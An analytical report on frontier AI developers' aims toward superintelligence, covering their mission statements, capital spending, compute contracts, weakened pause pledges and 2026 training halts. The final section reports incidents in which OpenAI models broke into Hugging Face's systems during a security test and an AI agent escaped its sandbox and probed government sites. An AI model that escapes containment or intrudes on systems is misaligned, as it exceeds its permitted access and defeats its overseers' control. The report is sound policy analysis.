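Anthropic's founders had to explain why people who feared AI should start another AI company. Amodei answers that the danger depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. A careful company at the frontier could make its own models safer and lead its rivals to do the same. He judges Anthropic's success by whether the total risk is lower than it would have been without the company.

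Amodei calls the effect on rivals a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and detailed analyses of the risks help the public supervise the industry. Anthropic's good practices also attract recruits. When someone accepts a job because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that it was the reason. He reports that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always take much more interest in the practice.

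This argument is stronger than the one for SSI because it doesn't depend on Anthropic beating other developers. In the invented example for SSI, the company lowered a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by only half a percentage point. If Anthropic's influence led every developer to cut its risk by a tenth, the chance would fall by two percentage points.

The objection to SSI, that its progress gives rivals a reason to hurry, is stronger for a company in the lead. Amodei concedes this, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which he calls a real tension. In the same invented example, if Anthropic's lead brought dangerous systems forward by a year, and losing that year of safety research raised the risk by two points, Anthropic would have achieved no net reduction in risk.

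He replies that Anthropic has spent six years managing the tension, with many mistakes, and that its record supports the strategy overall. He writes that the company has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. In a footnote, he adds that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front.

Giving up revenue is good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but a sincere company can still do more harm than good. Judging whether its strategy worked would require comparing the present with a world in which Anthropic never existed, so the best available evidence is what rivals have copied. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, although governments and outside researchers were asking for such frameworks at the same time. In 2026, the White House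 Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's on embedded evaluators.

Publishing a framework takes little effort and may help a company recruit. A company that slows down loses customers to those that don't, so its rivals have much less reason to copy it. The Race to the Top therefore works worst on speed, which is also where a leading developer does the most damage. Amodei may partly agree, since he has turned to governments to limit speed. In June he wanted an authority modelled on the American aviation regulator, with power to block a dangerous model. In November he proposed legislation with "speed limits" that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A developer that asks for such laws is inviting what Chalmers calls active prevention, at least of the most extreme step.

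Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing altogether. He considers it infeasible, and also undesirable because the benefits are great, authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he believes careful developers can build it safely. The point about authoritarian states fits awkwardly with his assurance that the Race to the Top is not a rush to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes the unsafe kind. Even if Anthropic isn't racing its American rivals in that sense, he wants democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, which is the same reasoning Chalmers heard at West Point.

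Amodei attaches a limit to the last of these reasons, writing that if Anthropic ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, "we would stop". This goes further than most developers' promises because it doesn't depend on what rivals do. But it does depend on what Anthropic's own leaders believe. They have a strong incentive not to conclude that safe AI is impossible, and Amodei names no test result that would change their minds. For now, the company has delayed its next large training run, a more modest form of restraint that is easier to check.

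### Microsoft and "humanist superintelligence"

Microsoft was slow to start its own project, partly because of its contract with OpenAI. Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, joined in March 2024 to run Microsoft's consumer AI business, but the contract limited what he could do there (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*). New terms in October 2025 left Microsoft free to pursue AGI by itself. On 6 November it announced the MAI Superintelligence Team (MAI, for Microsoft AI). Suleyman would lead it, and Microsoft AI's chief scientist, Karén Simonyan, and other core researchers would shift their focus to the new goal, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

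Microsoft's circumstances at least partly explain its earlier inactivity, which an observer might have taken for a lack of interest. Within weeks of those circumstances changing, it had a superintelligence team. Microsoft also had a commercial motive, which was to stop depending on a supplier that was becoming a competitor.

Suleyman's founding essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), defines AGI as AI that matches people at all tasks and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond them. Humanist superintelligence is a restricted version, consisting of very advanced systems that always serve people, are directed at particular problems and "tend towards the domain specific". Suleyman rules out an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". He also rules out building superintelligence at any cost and rejects talk of a "race to AGI".

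The restriction follows from a worry about control. Suleyman asks how anyone could contain a system designed to keep getting smarter than its makers, and notes that because it would keep changing, they would have to keep succeeding forever. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer, and until someone does, he wants people to consider routes "both towards and away from superintelligence". Of the four companies' official statements, this comes closest to reluctance to build superintelligence, and it applies to the general, self-improving kind that Chalmers had in mind. Suleyman told Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be a "crazy suicide mission". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) describes the policy as putting human control ahead of maximum capability.

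It is less clear how much the restriction excludes. Suleyman's main example is medicine, where Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 per cent of the difficult published cases it was given, while doctors solved about 20 per cent at most. He calls the goal "medical superintelligence", though he describes it partly as expert-level diagnosis. Google DeepMind's definition would exclude such a system because it excels in only one field. But Suleyman also promises everyone an AI companion that will help them learn, act and feel supported, and such a companion is useful because it isn't confined to one domain.

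Limiting each system to one field might not be enough. *From AGI to ASI* describes a collective as one route to superintelligence, and suggests that it could include many specialists trading with one another in something like a market. If Microsoft built superhuman systems for medicine, energy and software and let them work together, the combination might come close to the unbounded system that Suleyman rejects. Restricting autonomy would probably do more than restricting subject matter, but he doesn't say how much autonomy is too much.

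Microsoft also gave up little when Suleyman made the promise. His team was only starting to catch up and was not about to build a general superintelligence. Microsoft still had rights to OpenAI's future models, so it could sell such a system without building one itself.

### Microsoft's statements in 2026

Microsoft has since set out its limits in more detail in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it published as a draft in September 2026. The 37-page document concerns human control over superintelligence, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, and Microsoft intends it to guide the models it develops in 2027 and later. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for those models in a Reuters interview, published in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).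 Microsoft can still revise the draft, and it can choose how far to follow the code.

On the same day, Suleyman said that "now's the time" for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety. He told Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, that this would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. Disclosure would help with the collective action problem he described in 2025, when he warned that less safe forms of superintelligence might develop faster than safe ones. Microsoft would also get some indication of how far behind it was.

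In November Suleyman said that AI improving AI made him "really, really nervous". Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, contrasted this with Microsoft still racing towards the frontier and putting AI agents into Windows. The contrast is a little unfair, because an agent that manages files on a laptop is not redesigning itself. A fairer question is whether Suleyman's team uses AI to speed up its research, as OpenAI does.

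Two days later he supported an OpenAI initiative on transparency and wrote that everyone in the industry was there to build safe and truly beneficial AGI, according to the Chinese news report *微软AI负责人苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (新浪网, 2026). A year earlier he had rejected the idea of a race to AGI. The two statements are compatible, because people can share a goal without racing to reach it. But naming AGI as the common goal is hard to reconcile with a preference for systems that keep to one domain, since AGI is general by definition.

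Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has moved in the same direction. In February 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that companies announcing their own AGI milestones were engaged in "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real test was economic growth. By September 2026 he insisted that any pursuit of superintelligence must help humanity and leave people in control (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). In November he defended the word "superintelligence" (Quasim, 2026, *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*).

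Later that month Nadella described himself as "AGI-pilled", slang for someone who has come to believe in AGI, but only about AI's possible effects on the economy, according to Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026). Someone could predict those effects without wanting to build AGI. Nadella seems to have adopted his industry's vocabulary while still measuring success as he did before.

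### SpaceXAI: from a pause letter to a prospectus

Musk has warned about AI for longer than most of his competitors, and he was one of OpenAI's founders in 2015. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He had incorporated X.AI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared.

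Musk announced xAI in July 2023, with staff from DeepMind, Microsoft and elsewhere, and said its mission was to "understand the true nature of the universe" (Metz and McBride, 2023, *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*). Hit 96.7, a radio station in the United Arab Emirates, reported that he had already accused OpenAI, Google and others of ignoring the risks to humanity. Two days after the announcement, he said the plan was to build "a good AGI" to understand the universe, and that xAI was definitely competing with OpenAI (Fortune, 2023).

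A cynical reading is that Musk wanted his rivals to pause while he caught up, and the date of xAI's incorporation supports it. He did not break the letter's terms, however. The letter objected only to systems stronger than GPT-4, and xAI's first model, Grok, was weaker and came out in November, after the six-month pause would have ended. Musk said he would pause the development of digital superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would try to build AI in a good way. By his own account, he was reluctant to start a new developer within months of calling for a pause, and did so partly because he feared what others would build.

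Musk also had a theory of why his AI would be safe. He argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people is more interesting than one without them. Genewein and colleagues lend this some support by suggesting that agents whose only goal is to gain knowledge might avoid irreversible changes and prefer cooperation, because one agent can learn something without depriving another of it.

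But such an agent would still need energy and computers for its investigations, and it would have to take them from somebody. The same paper describes how systems with almost any goal may seek such resources. Curiosity doesn't guarantee kindness either, since scientists harm some of the animals they find interesting. Asking a chatbot to be truthful is also very different from building an agent whose only goal is to gain knowledge.

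xAI, which now calls itself SpaceXAI, acquired X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and was itself acquired by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in February 2026. The merger with SpaceX combined AI development with the ability to launch satellites, and SpaceX hopes to start putting data centres in orbit as early as 2028. xAI lost about twice its revenue in 2025, while SpaceX had a profitable satellite internet service. Musk controlled both companies, so he may have been using SpaceX to rescue xAI. Whether or not he was, he chose to keep funding frontier AI at SpaceX's expense.

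The stated aim varies with the audience. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), written for prospective investors, gives the mission as making life multiplanetary, understanding "the true nature of the universe" and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". SpaceXAI's *Careers* page, written for potential recruits, describes the team as "on a mission to understand the universe". SpaceXAI's *Understand the Universe*, a community page about its supercomputer in Memphis, gives the much more modest mission of building "AI tools that assist researchers".

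None of these statements mentions AGI, which Musk had named as the plan in 2023. The filing's long glossary defines "frontier model" and "lunar mass driver" but not AGI or superintelligence. The omission may be a legal precaution, because investors can sue over misleading claims in a prospectus and AGI has no agreed definition. The plans are still ambitious. SpaceX is developing a platform called Macrohard, which it hopes will lead to a software company run entirely by AI, and it expects a presence on the Moon to let it add terawatts of computing each year. A better chatbot would not require that much computing, although announcing plans for the Moon does not show that SpaceX will carry them out.

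SpaceX presents truth-seeking as the principle behind Grok, and defines it as the relentless pursuit of what is objectively true. This principle concerns how the system should reason and sets no limit on how capable it may become.

### The four aims side by side

The table below shows how each company words its aim, one organisational step it has taken towards that aim, and the closest thing it has to a limit on what it will build.

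| Company | Stated aim | Move since 2023 | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Merger of DeepMind and Google Brain, April 2023 | No ceiling on capability; a safety framework sets conditions for dangerous abilities |
| Anthropic | Ensure the world "safely makes the transition through transformative AI" | Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2023 | Would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible |
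| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" that always serves people | MAI Superintelligence Team, November 2025 | No unbounded, highly autonomous system |
| SpaceXAI | "Understand the universe" | Merger with SpaceX, February 2026 | None in its mission statements |

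## What the developers are spending

OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft all need far more chips, data centres and electricity than they did in 2023. Some build data centres and others mostly rent them. The largest builders are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, whose combined capital expenditure has grown about fivefold in three years. Amazon trains its own models, but it is included here mainly because it supplies computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI.

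### Capital expenditure since 2023

The table gives each company's capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The figures up to 2025 come from annual reports and quarterly results. The 2026 figures are forecasts as they stood after the companies reported results in October.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.4 | 195–205 |
| Amazon | 48.1 | 77.7 | 128.3 | about 220 |
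| Meta | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft (calendar years) | 41.2 | 75.6 | 118.0 | about 170 |
| Total | 149.7 | 245.0 | 409.9 | 720–740 |

Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and would need to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion to meet its plan, as Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Amazon raised its forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion in July and kept it there, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Meta raised the low end of its spending range by $5 billion (EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026)). Microsoft's figure comes from its chief financial officer, Amy Hood. Late deliveries from outside suppliers held down the company's spending that quarter, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft’s cloud growth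 accelerates, and so too does the spending*.

Each of the four spent more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole of 2023. Amazon spent $75.9 billion in those three months and expects a significant increase in 2027, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Meta had not set a spending range for 2027 but said it would keep investing substantially.

The rows are not quite comparable. Microsoft's financial year runs from July to June, so the table adds up its quarters by calendar year. The companies also treat leases differently. For a ten-year finance lease, which works much like buying on credit, on a $10 billion data centre, Microsoft would count the whole $10 billion when the lease begins. Meta would count only the repayments, roughly $1 billion a year, and the figures for Alphabet and Amazon would leave the lease out. Amazon also subtracts incentives and proceeds from equipment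 sales, and its total includes robots and satellites. These differences are far too small to explain a fivefold increase.

### Alphabet's spending against its income

Alphabet won't have full-year figures for 2026 until early 2027, but its third-quarter figures can fairly be compared with those for the same quarter of 2023.

Alphabet's revenue was $127.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), and its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, or 40 per cent of revenue. In the same quarter of 2023, its capital expenditure was $8.1 billion, or 10.5 per cent of its $76.7 billion revenue.

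Operating cash flow, the cash left after running costs and before any investment, is a better measure of what a company can afford than revenue, most of which goes on those costs. In the 2023 quarter, Alphabet invested 26 per cent of its $30.7 billion operating cash flow. In the 2026 quarter, it invested $51.4 billion, which was 121 per cent of its $42.3 billion operating cash flow.

The quarterly figure is a little misleading because, as Rijo points out, unsold equipment, unpaid customer bills and similar items tied up $17.4 billion of Alphabet's cash. Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet still invested 104 per cent of its $127.1 billion operating cash flow, up from 32 per cent in the whole of 2023.

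Alphabet is investing in AI with enough conviction to upset its shareholders. It bought back no shares in the quarter, although it had been doing so a year earlier. Its share price fell about 10 per cent after it published the results, partly because revenue was weaker than analysts expected. Its aim could be superintelligence, but a company without that aim would also build data centres for a business growing this fast. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year, to $30.7 billion, and its advertising revenue grew by 11 per cent.

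### Stargate

Much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's expansion doesn't appear in their capital expenditure, because other companies build most of their data centres. The best-known example is Stargate, OpenAI's venture with the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. People often quote its announced size as though the partners had already spent the money.

In January 2025 the partners said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. They later described the target as 10 gigawatts of capacity, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

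The contracts were smaller. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI agreed with Oracle to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, a deal OpenAI valued at more than $300 billion over five years. That September, OpenAI reported nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, though planning a site did not yet commit the company to paying for it.

When OpenAI published those totals, it was using only part of one site, in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle had begun delivering racks of Nvidia chips in June. The whole Abilene campus was due to reach about 1.2 gigawatts, or an eighth of the announced target. The Oracle contract is better evidence of OpenAI's intent than the Stargate announcement because Oracle can demand payment.

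### Compute contracts

OpenAI signed other large contracts that autumn. Under its new terms with Microsoft, it agreed to buy a further $250 billion of cloud services, and in November it agreed to buy $38 billion from Amazon over seven years. By September 2026, OpenAI's total was $750 billion, according to *AI*, a newsletter post by the investor Michael Parekh (2026). That is a little over half of the $1.4 trillion plan OpenAI had described a year earlier.

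OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, made public by the writer Ed Zitron, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors, close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Parekh's total is 57 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, though the payments are spread over many years and the revenue is growing fast.

Anthropic's commitments are better documented because it had to disclose them when it prepared to go public. By November 2026 it had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half is due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion within twelve months. Lower totals in earlier reports cover narrower groups of contracts.

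Anthropic must pay part of the money whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimum at $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, although Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver. Anthropic also plans its own data centres (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

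Many of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. At the end of September the company had $13.8 billion of contracted future revenue, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, which collects data on private businesses. Anthropic's own purchase commitments were about 65 times as large.

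These contracts are installment costs in CSET's sense, since they fall due for years. They show that Anthropic expects to need enormous amounts of compute, but they do not commit it to any particular use. Amodei gave a commercial explanation for them at a conference in December 2025, saying that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows what revenue the capacity will bring. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company plans around a scenario near the tenth percentile of its growth forecasts, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. A leader staking everything on reaching superintelligence first would presumably accept more risk.

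### Borrowing and selling shares

Until recently the largest technology companies could pay for almost everything from their own income, but three of them have now reported negative free cash flow, meaning that their capital expenditure exceeded their operating cash flow. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, compared with $14.8 billion a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter and Meta's was minus $2.1 billion. Microsoft's was still positive, and Hood expected it to stay positive through the financial year.

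Alphabet raised several times the amount of its gap in the quarter, with $28.7 billion from bonds and $12.4 billion from new shares. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. $300 billion is about two-fifths of the capital expenditure in the table, though the Bank may not have counted exactly the same companies, and companies also borrow for other purposes.

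The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which means problems in one place are more likely to spread. Google's relationship with Anthropic is an example of circular financing. Google owns part of Anthropic, Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion for computing, and when Anthropic's value rises, so do the reported profits of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In the second quarter of 2026, Alphabet gained $99 billion on its shareholdings, chiefly in SpaceX and Anthropic. The arrangement works well while everyone expects growth, but if Anthropic's customers spent less, Google could lose a major computing customer and part of the value of its investment at the same time.

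In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares to the public at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $62.5 billion. It already had $95.6 billion in cash. The research group Epoch AI used Anthropic as its case study in Hutcheson (2026), *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, and concluded that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first limit on compute growth.

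Debt affects what developers want to do as well as what they can do. A company that borrows must pay interest whatever happens, so its decision is harder to reverse and more informative about its intentions. But lenders want regular payments, and superintelligence that is still years away brings in no money to make them. Borrowing therefore gives a developer a reason to favour products that people will pay for now, even if its founders care more about superintelligence. If lenders lost confidence, developers might have to slow down even if they wanted to continue, which Chalmers would call a situational defeater.

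### What executives tell investors

Three of the four largest spenders justify the money mostly by citing customer demand. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that customers were taking AI chips almost as fast as Amazon installed them. He expects AWS, the company's cloud business, to grow by about 40 per cent in each of the next two years and to pass $1 trillion in yearly revenue within five to ten years. He called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and described it as a chance for Amazon to become much bigger.

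Microsoft's Amy Hood said that demand still exceeded supply and that the company was investing in what customers need to build and expand AI applications (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*). About three-quarters of its capital expenditure went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, up from half a year earlier. 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026) interprets the change as a preference for equipment that earns revenue quickly.

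These explanations are consistent with the companies' backlogs, meaning the value of what customers have contracted to buy but not yet received. AWS had a backlog of $578 billion, and Microsoft had $677 billion of contracted business revenue still to come, according to its *FY27 Q1* results. Google's cloud backlog had passed $500 billion by July (财联社's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价？* (2026)). The three backlogs total about three times what the companies plan to spend in 2026.

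In its October results, Meta (2026) reported capital expenditure of $34.9 billion, or 54 per cent of its revenue for the quarter. Advertising made up $63.1 billion of the $64.6 billion in revenue, so Meta has no backlog of cloud customers like Amazon's to explain the spending. Meta quoted Zuckerberg on the quarter's "major milestones" towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". It has not reported whether its Muse models bring in any revenue of their own.

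Meta's advertising business gives it another reason to spend. Its average price per ad rose by 14 per cent in a year, and the company says its AI work helps to hold people's attention and sell ads. Susan Li, its chief financial officer, said that Muse models had begun to take over analysing posts and ads, and that in tests they cost less than a fifth as much per item as before.

In October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that nobody knew when superintelligence would arrive, and that Meta should build capacity early to be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence took longer, he said, Meta would use the extra computing power in its existing business, which was mainly advertising. At worst, it would build more slowly for a while until it needed all the capacity it had.

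### Research, training and serving

How developers use their compute is more informative than how much they buy. Serving, which means running finished models for customers, brings in revenue immediately. Training creates new models, and research includes the many smaller experiments developers run to learn how to train them. Neither brings in revenue until later.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training and about $2 billion on serving models to users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and for models that OpenAI never released, rather than for the final training of released models. About 70 per cent of OpenAI's compute budget was therefore an investment in future systems. OpenAI had far fewer paying customers in 2024 than it does now.

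Anthropic's prospectus allows a newer estimate. Kahn puts the company's costs for the first half of 2026 at $9.7 billion for the computing and infrastructure behind research and development, and $2.4 billion for serving customers. These add up to $12.1 billion, but the company's total compute and infrastructure expense for the period was $8.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The two figures therefore can't both be pure computing costs, and the $9.7 billion probably includes salaries and other research costs.

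If serving customers took no more than $2.4 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion in compute spending, then at least $6.5 billion, or about 73 per cent, went elsewhere, presumably mostly to research and training. That share is close to OpenAI's in 2024. The true figure would be lower if Anthropic records some of the cost of serving users, such as those who use Claude for free, under another heading.

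This share is surprisingly high for a company whose sales had grown fourteenfold in a year. Anthropic could have used more of its chips to serve customers, and it seems to have been short of chips, since it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter. In the first half of the year, it earned nearly $7 of revenue for every dollar it spent on serving customers. At that rate, moving a tenth of the $6.5 billion from research to serving customers would have brought in more than $4 billion. The real gain would have been smaller, because extra capacity earns less than the average and customers soon leave a developer whose models fall behind, but Anthropic is clearly giving up current sales to do research.

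Research could still be a purely commercial investment. Drug companies also spend heavily on products that don't exist yet, because they expect to sell them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, which would help show what the research is for, and includes Anthropic's own figures. In one week in July 2026, about 12 per cent of Anthropic's research compute went to research that AI systems carried out, and about 6 per cent went to safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 12 per cent is directly relevant to superintelligence because I. J. Good's argument requires machines that do AI research. A single week doesn't show a trend, but a share that kept rising would be hard to explain as routine product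 development, unless automated research became the cheapest way to improve products.

### A bet on superintelligence or ordinary demand

One reading of this spending is that the developers expect AI to become far more capable, want to be the first to build superintelligence, and think the company with the most compute will get there first. The other is that they are expanding because people and businesses want more AI services than they can supply.

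Revenue growth has strengthened the case that ordinary demand explains the developers' spending, since any company with sales like theirs would want more computers, whatever it thought about superintelligence. In the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent $2.3 billion on compute and infrastructure, against revenue of $1.2 billion. A year later the cost was 55 per cent of revenue. Epoch AI's Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Its sales have lately grown faster still. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* by Epoch AI's You and Bye (2026).

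However, this demand partly depends on the bet, because the developers are among the cloud companies' biggest customers. Anthropic's minimum commitments would make up about a fifth of Amazon's backlog and perhaps a quarter of Google's, if the backlogs already included them. OpenAI's $250 billion agreement with Microsoft, much of which had presumably yet to be spent, equals more than a third of Microsoft's contracted revenue. When Jassy or Hood says that customers want more capacity, some of those customers want it to train the next model. Amazon can therefore be meeting ordinary customer demand even if Anthropic uses the capacity for a more ambitious goal.

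So the cloud companies' spending is weak evidence of what they want. A supplier that cares only about rent will still build the data centre, just as SSI's investors could fund superintelligence without wanting it. The suppliers' indifference would not stop developers who want superintelligence, as long as the developers kept paying rent.

The most useful evidence for deciding between the two readings would be how a developer changes its spending when demand disappoints, rather than how much it spends in total. A company that is only serving customers should cut research as well as other spending, or shift research towards cheaper models and better products. A company spending mainly to reach superintelligence should cut products first and protect its largest training runs and most speculative research for as long as it can. No leading developer has faced that choice since 2023, because revenue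 has kept growing. Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent to 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but that is still too fast to count as disappointing demand.

It would also help to know whether developers sell their best models. A business that wants to sell AI services has good reason to sell its best model unless safety, cost or the law prevents it. If a developer regularly kept that model for its own research while customers were willing to pay for it, and gave none of those reasons, it would be giving up revenue for faster progress. The same would be true if it used chips it could rent out at a profit for experiments with no planned product.

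The present evidence suggests that outsiders can infer only a little about a developer's aims from how much it spends. The roughly $8 billion that SSI has raised would cover about two weeks of Amazon's capital expenditure, yet outsiders learned more about the aims of SSI's founders from the company's refusal to sell anything early than they can learn about Jassy's from Amazon's $220 billion. Meta's spending is somewhat more informative, because Zuckerberg told investors that he was building early in case superintelligence came soon, and Meta has no queue of cloud customers comparable to Amazon's that would explain the spending. The share of spending that goes to research at OpenAI and Anthropic is more informative still, since both companies could have earned more in the short run by spending less on systems that did not yet exist.

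## Training pauses, delays and proposed limits

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed training that they had the money, chips and staff to carry out. In Chalmers's terms, someone who can do a thing in reasonably favourable circumstances and still doesn't must lack the motivation. These decisions are therefore the strongest evidence that leading developers are somewhat disinclined to build superintelligence. Both companies had promised years earlier to stop under certain conditions, but they had since weakened those promises or left them out of newer documents.

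### Promises to stop

OpenAI made the oldest of these promises in its 2018 Charter. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development might turn into a race that left no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

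OpenAI would have to give up most of what it has worked for to keep this promise, but it risked little by making it, because it decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. Anthropic might qualify, given Amodei's June 2026 forecast of a "country of geniuses" within a year or two, yet OpenAI still competes with it. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic is no closer to AGI than it is, and that the promise covers only a project that gets close first. On that reading, the promise would not apply when two developers are equally close, which is when they have the most reason to hurry.

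In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a tiered framework for managing risk as models improve. The tiers, called AI Safety Levels, resemble laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter security and safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to pause training its own more powerful models if their abilities outpaced the safeguards their level required, regardless of what other companies did.

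Anthropic has revised the policy several times, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause no matter what its competitors did. Under the new version, it would delay development if it both led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

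Anthropic's 2023 pledge would have required it to stop training a model that lacked adequate safeguards, whoever was ahead, but the 2026 version allowed it to continue if a rival was ahead. The company can fairly say that revising a pledge openly is better than breaking it, and that if only the most careful developer stops, the others take the lead. That defence fits a company that would like to go slower, but not if it means falling behind. Anthropic also loosened its promise as the chance of having to keep it grew.

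Other developers have made similar promises. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them.

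### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first halted development in July 2026, after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. In August it slowed work on a model called Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy, includes a "Critical" threshold for the ability to carry out cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had such abilities. On 18 August the company explained its new safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the same day that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety.

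In this case a conditional commitment seems to have worked. OpenAI had written down a threshold in advance, found preliminary evidence that a model might have reached it, and slowed down before it was sure. But the slowdown was temporary, and by November OpenAI was selling versions of Astra.

The second halt came on 25 September, days after an AI agent got past the restrictions of its sandbox, an isolated training environment. OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them on any task that involved using tools, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). ChatGPT and the paid service for software developers kept running. OpenAI said it would abandon the training run and begin a new one with more measures to keep the model aligned. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI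 develops, Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.

OpenAI later wrote that it had paused "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. It lost the computing time already spent on the abandoned run. It also had contracts to pay for chips whether or not it was training on them, though it may have used them for something else. It protected its current revenue by keeping its products on sale.

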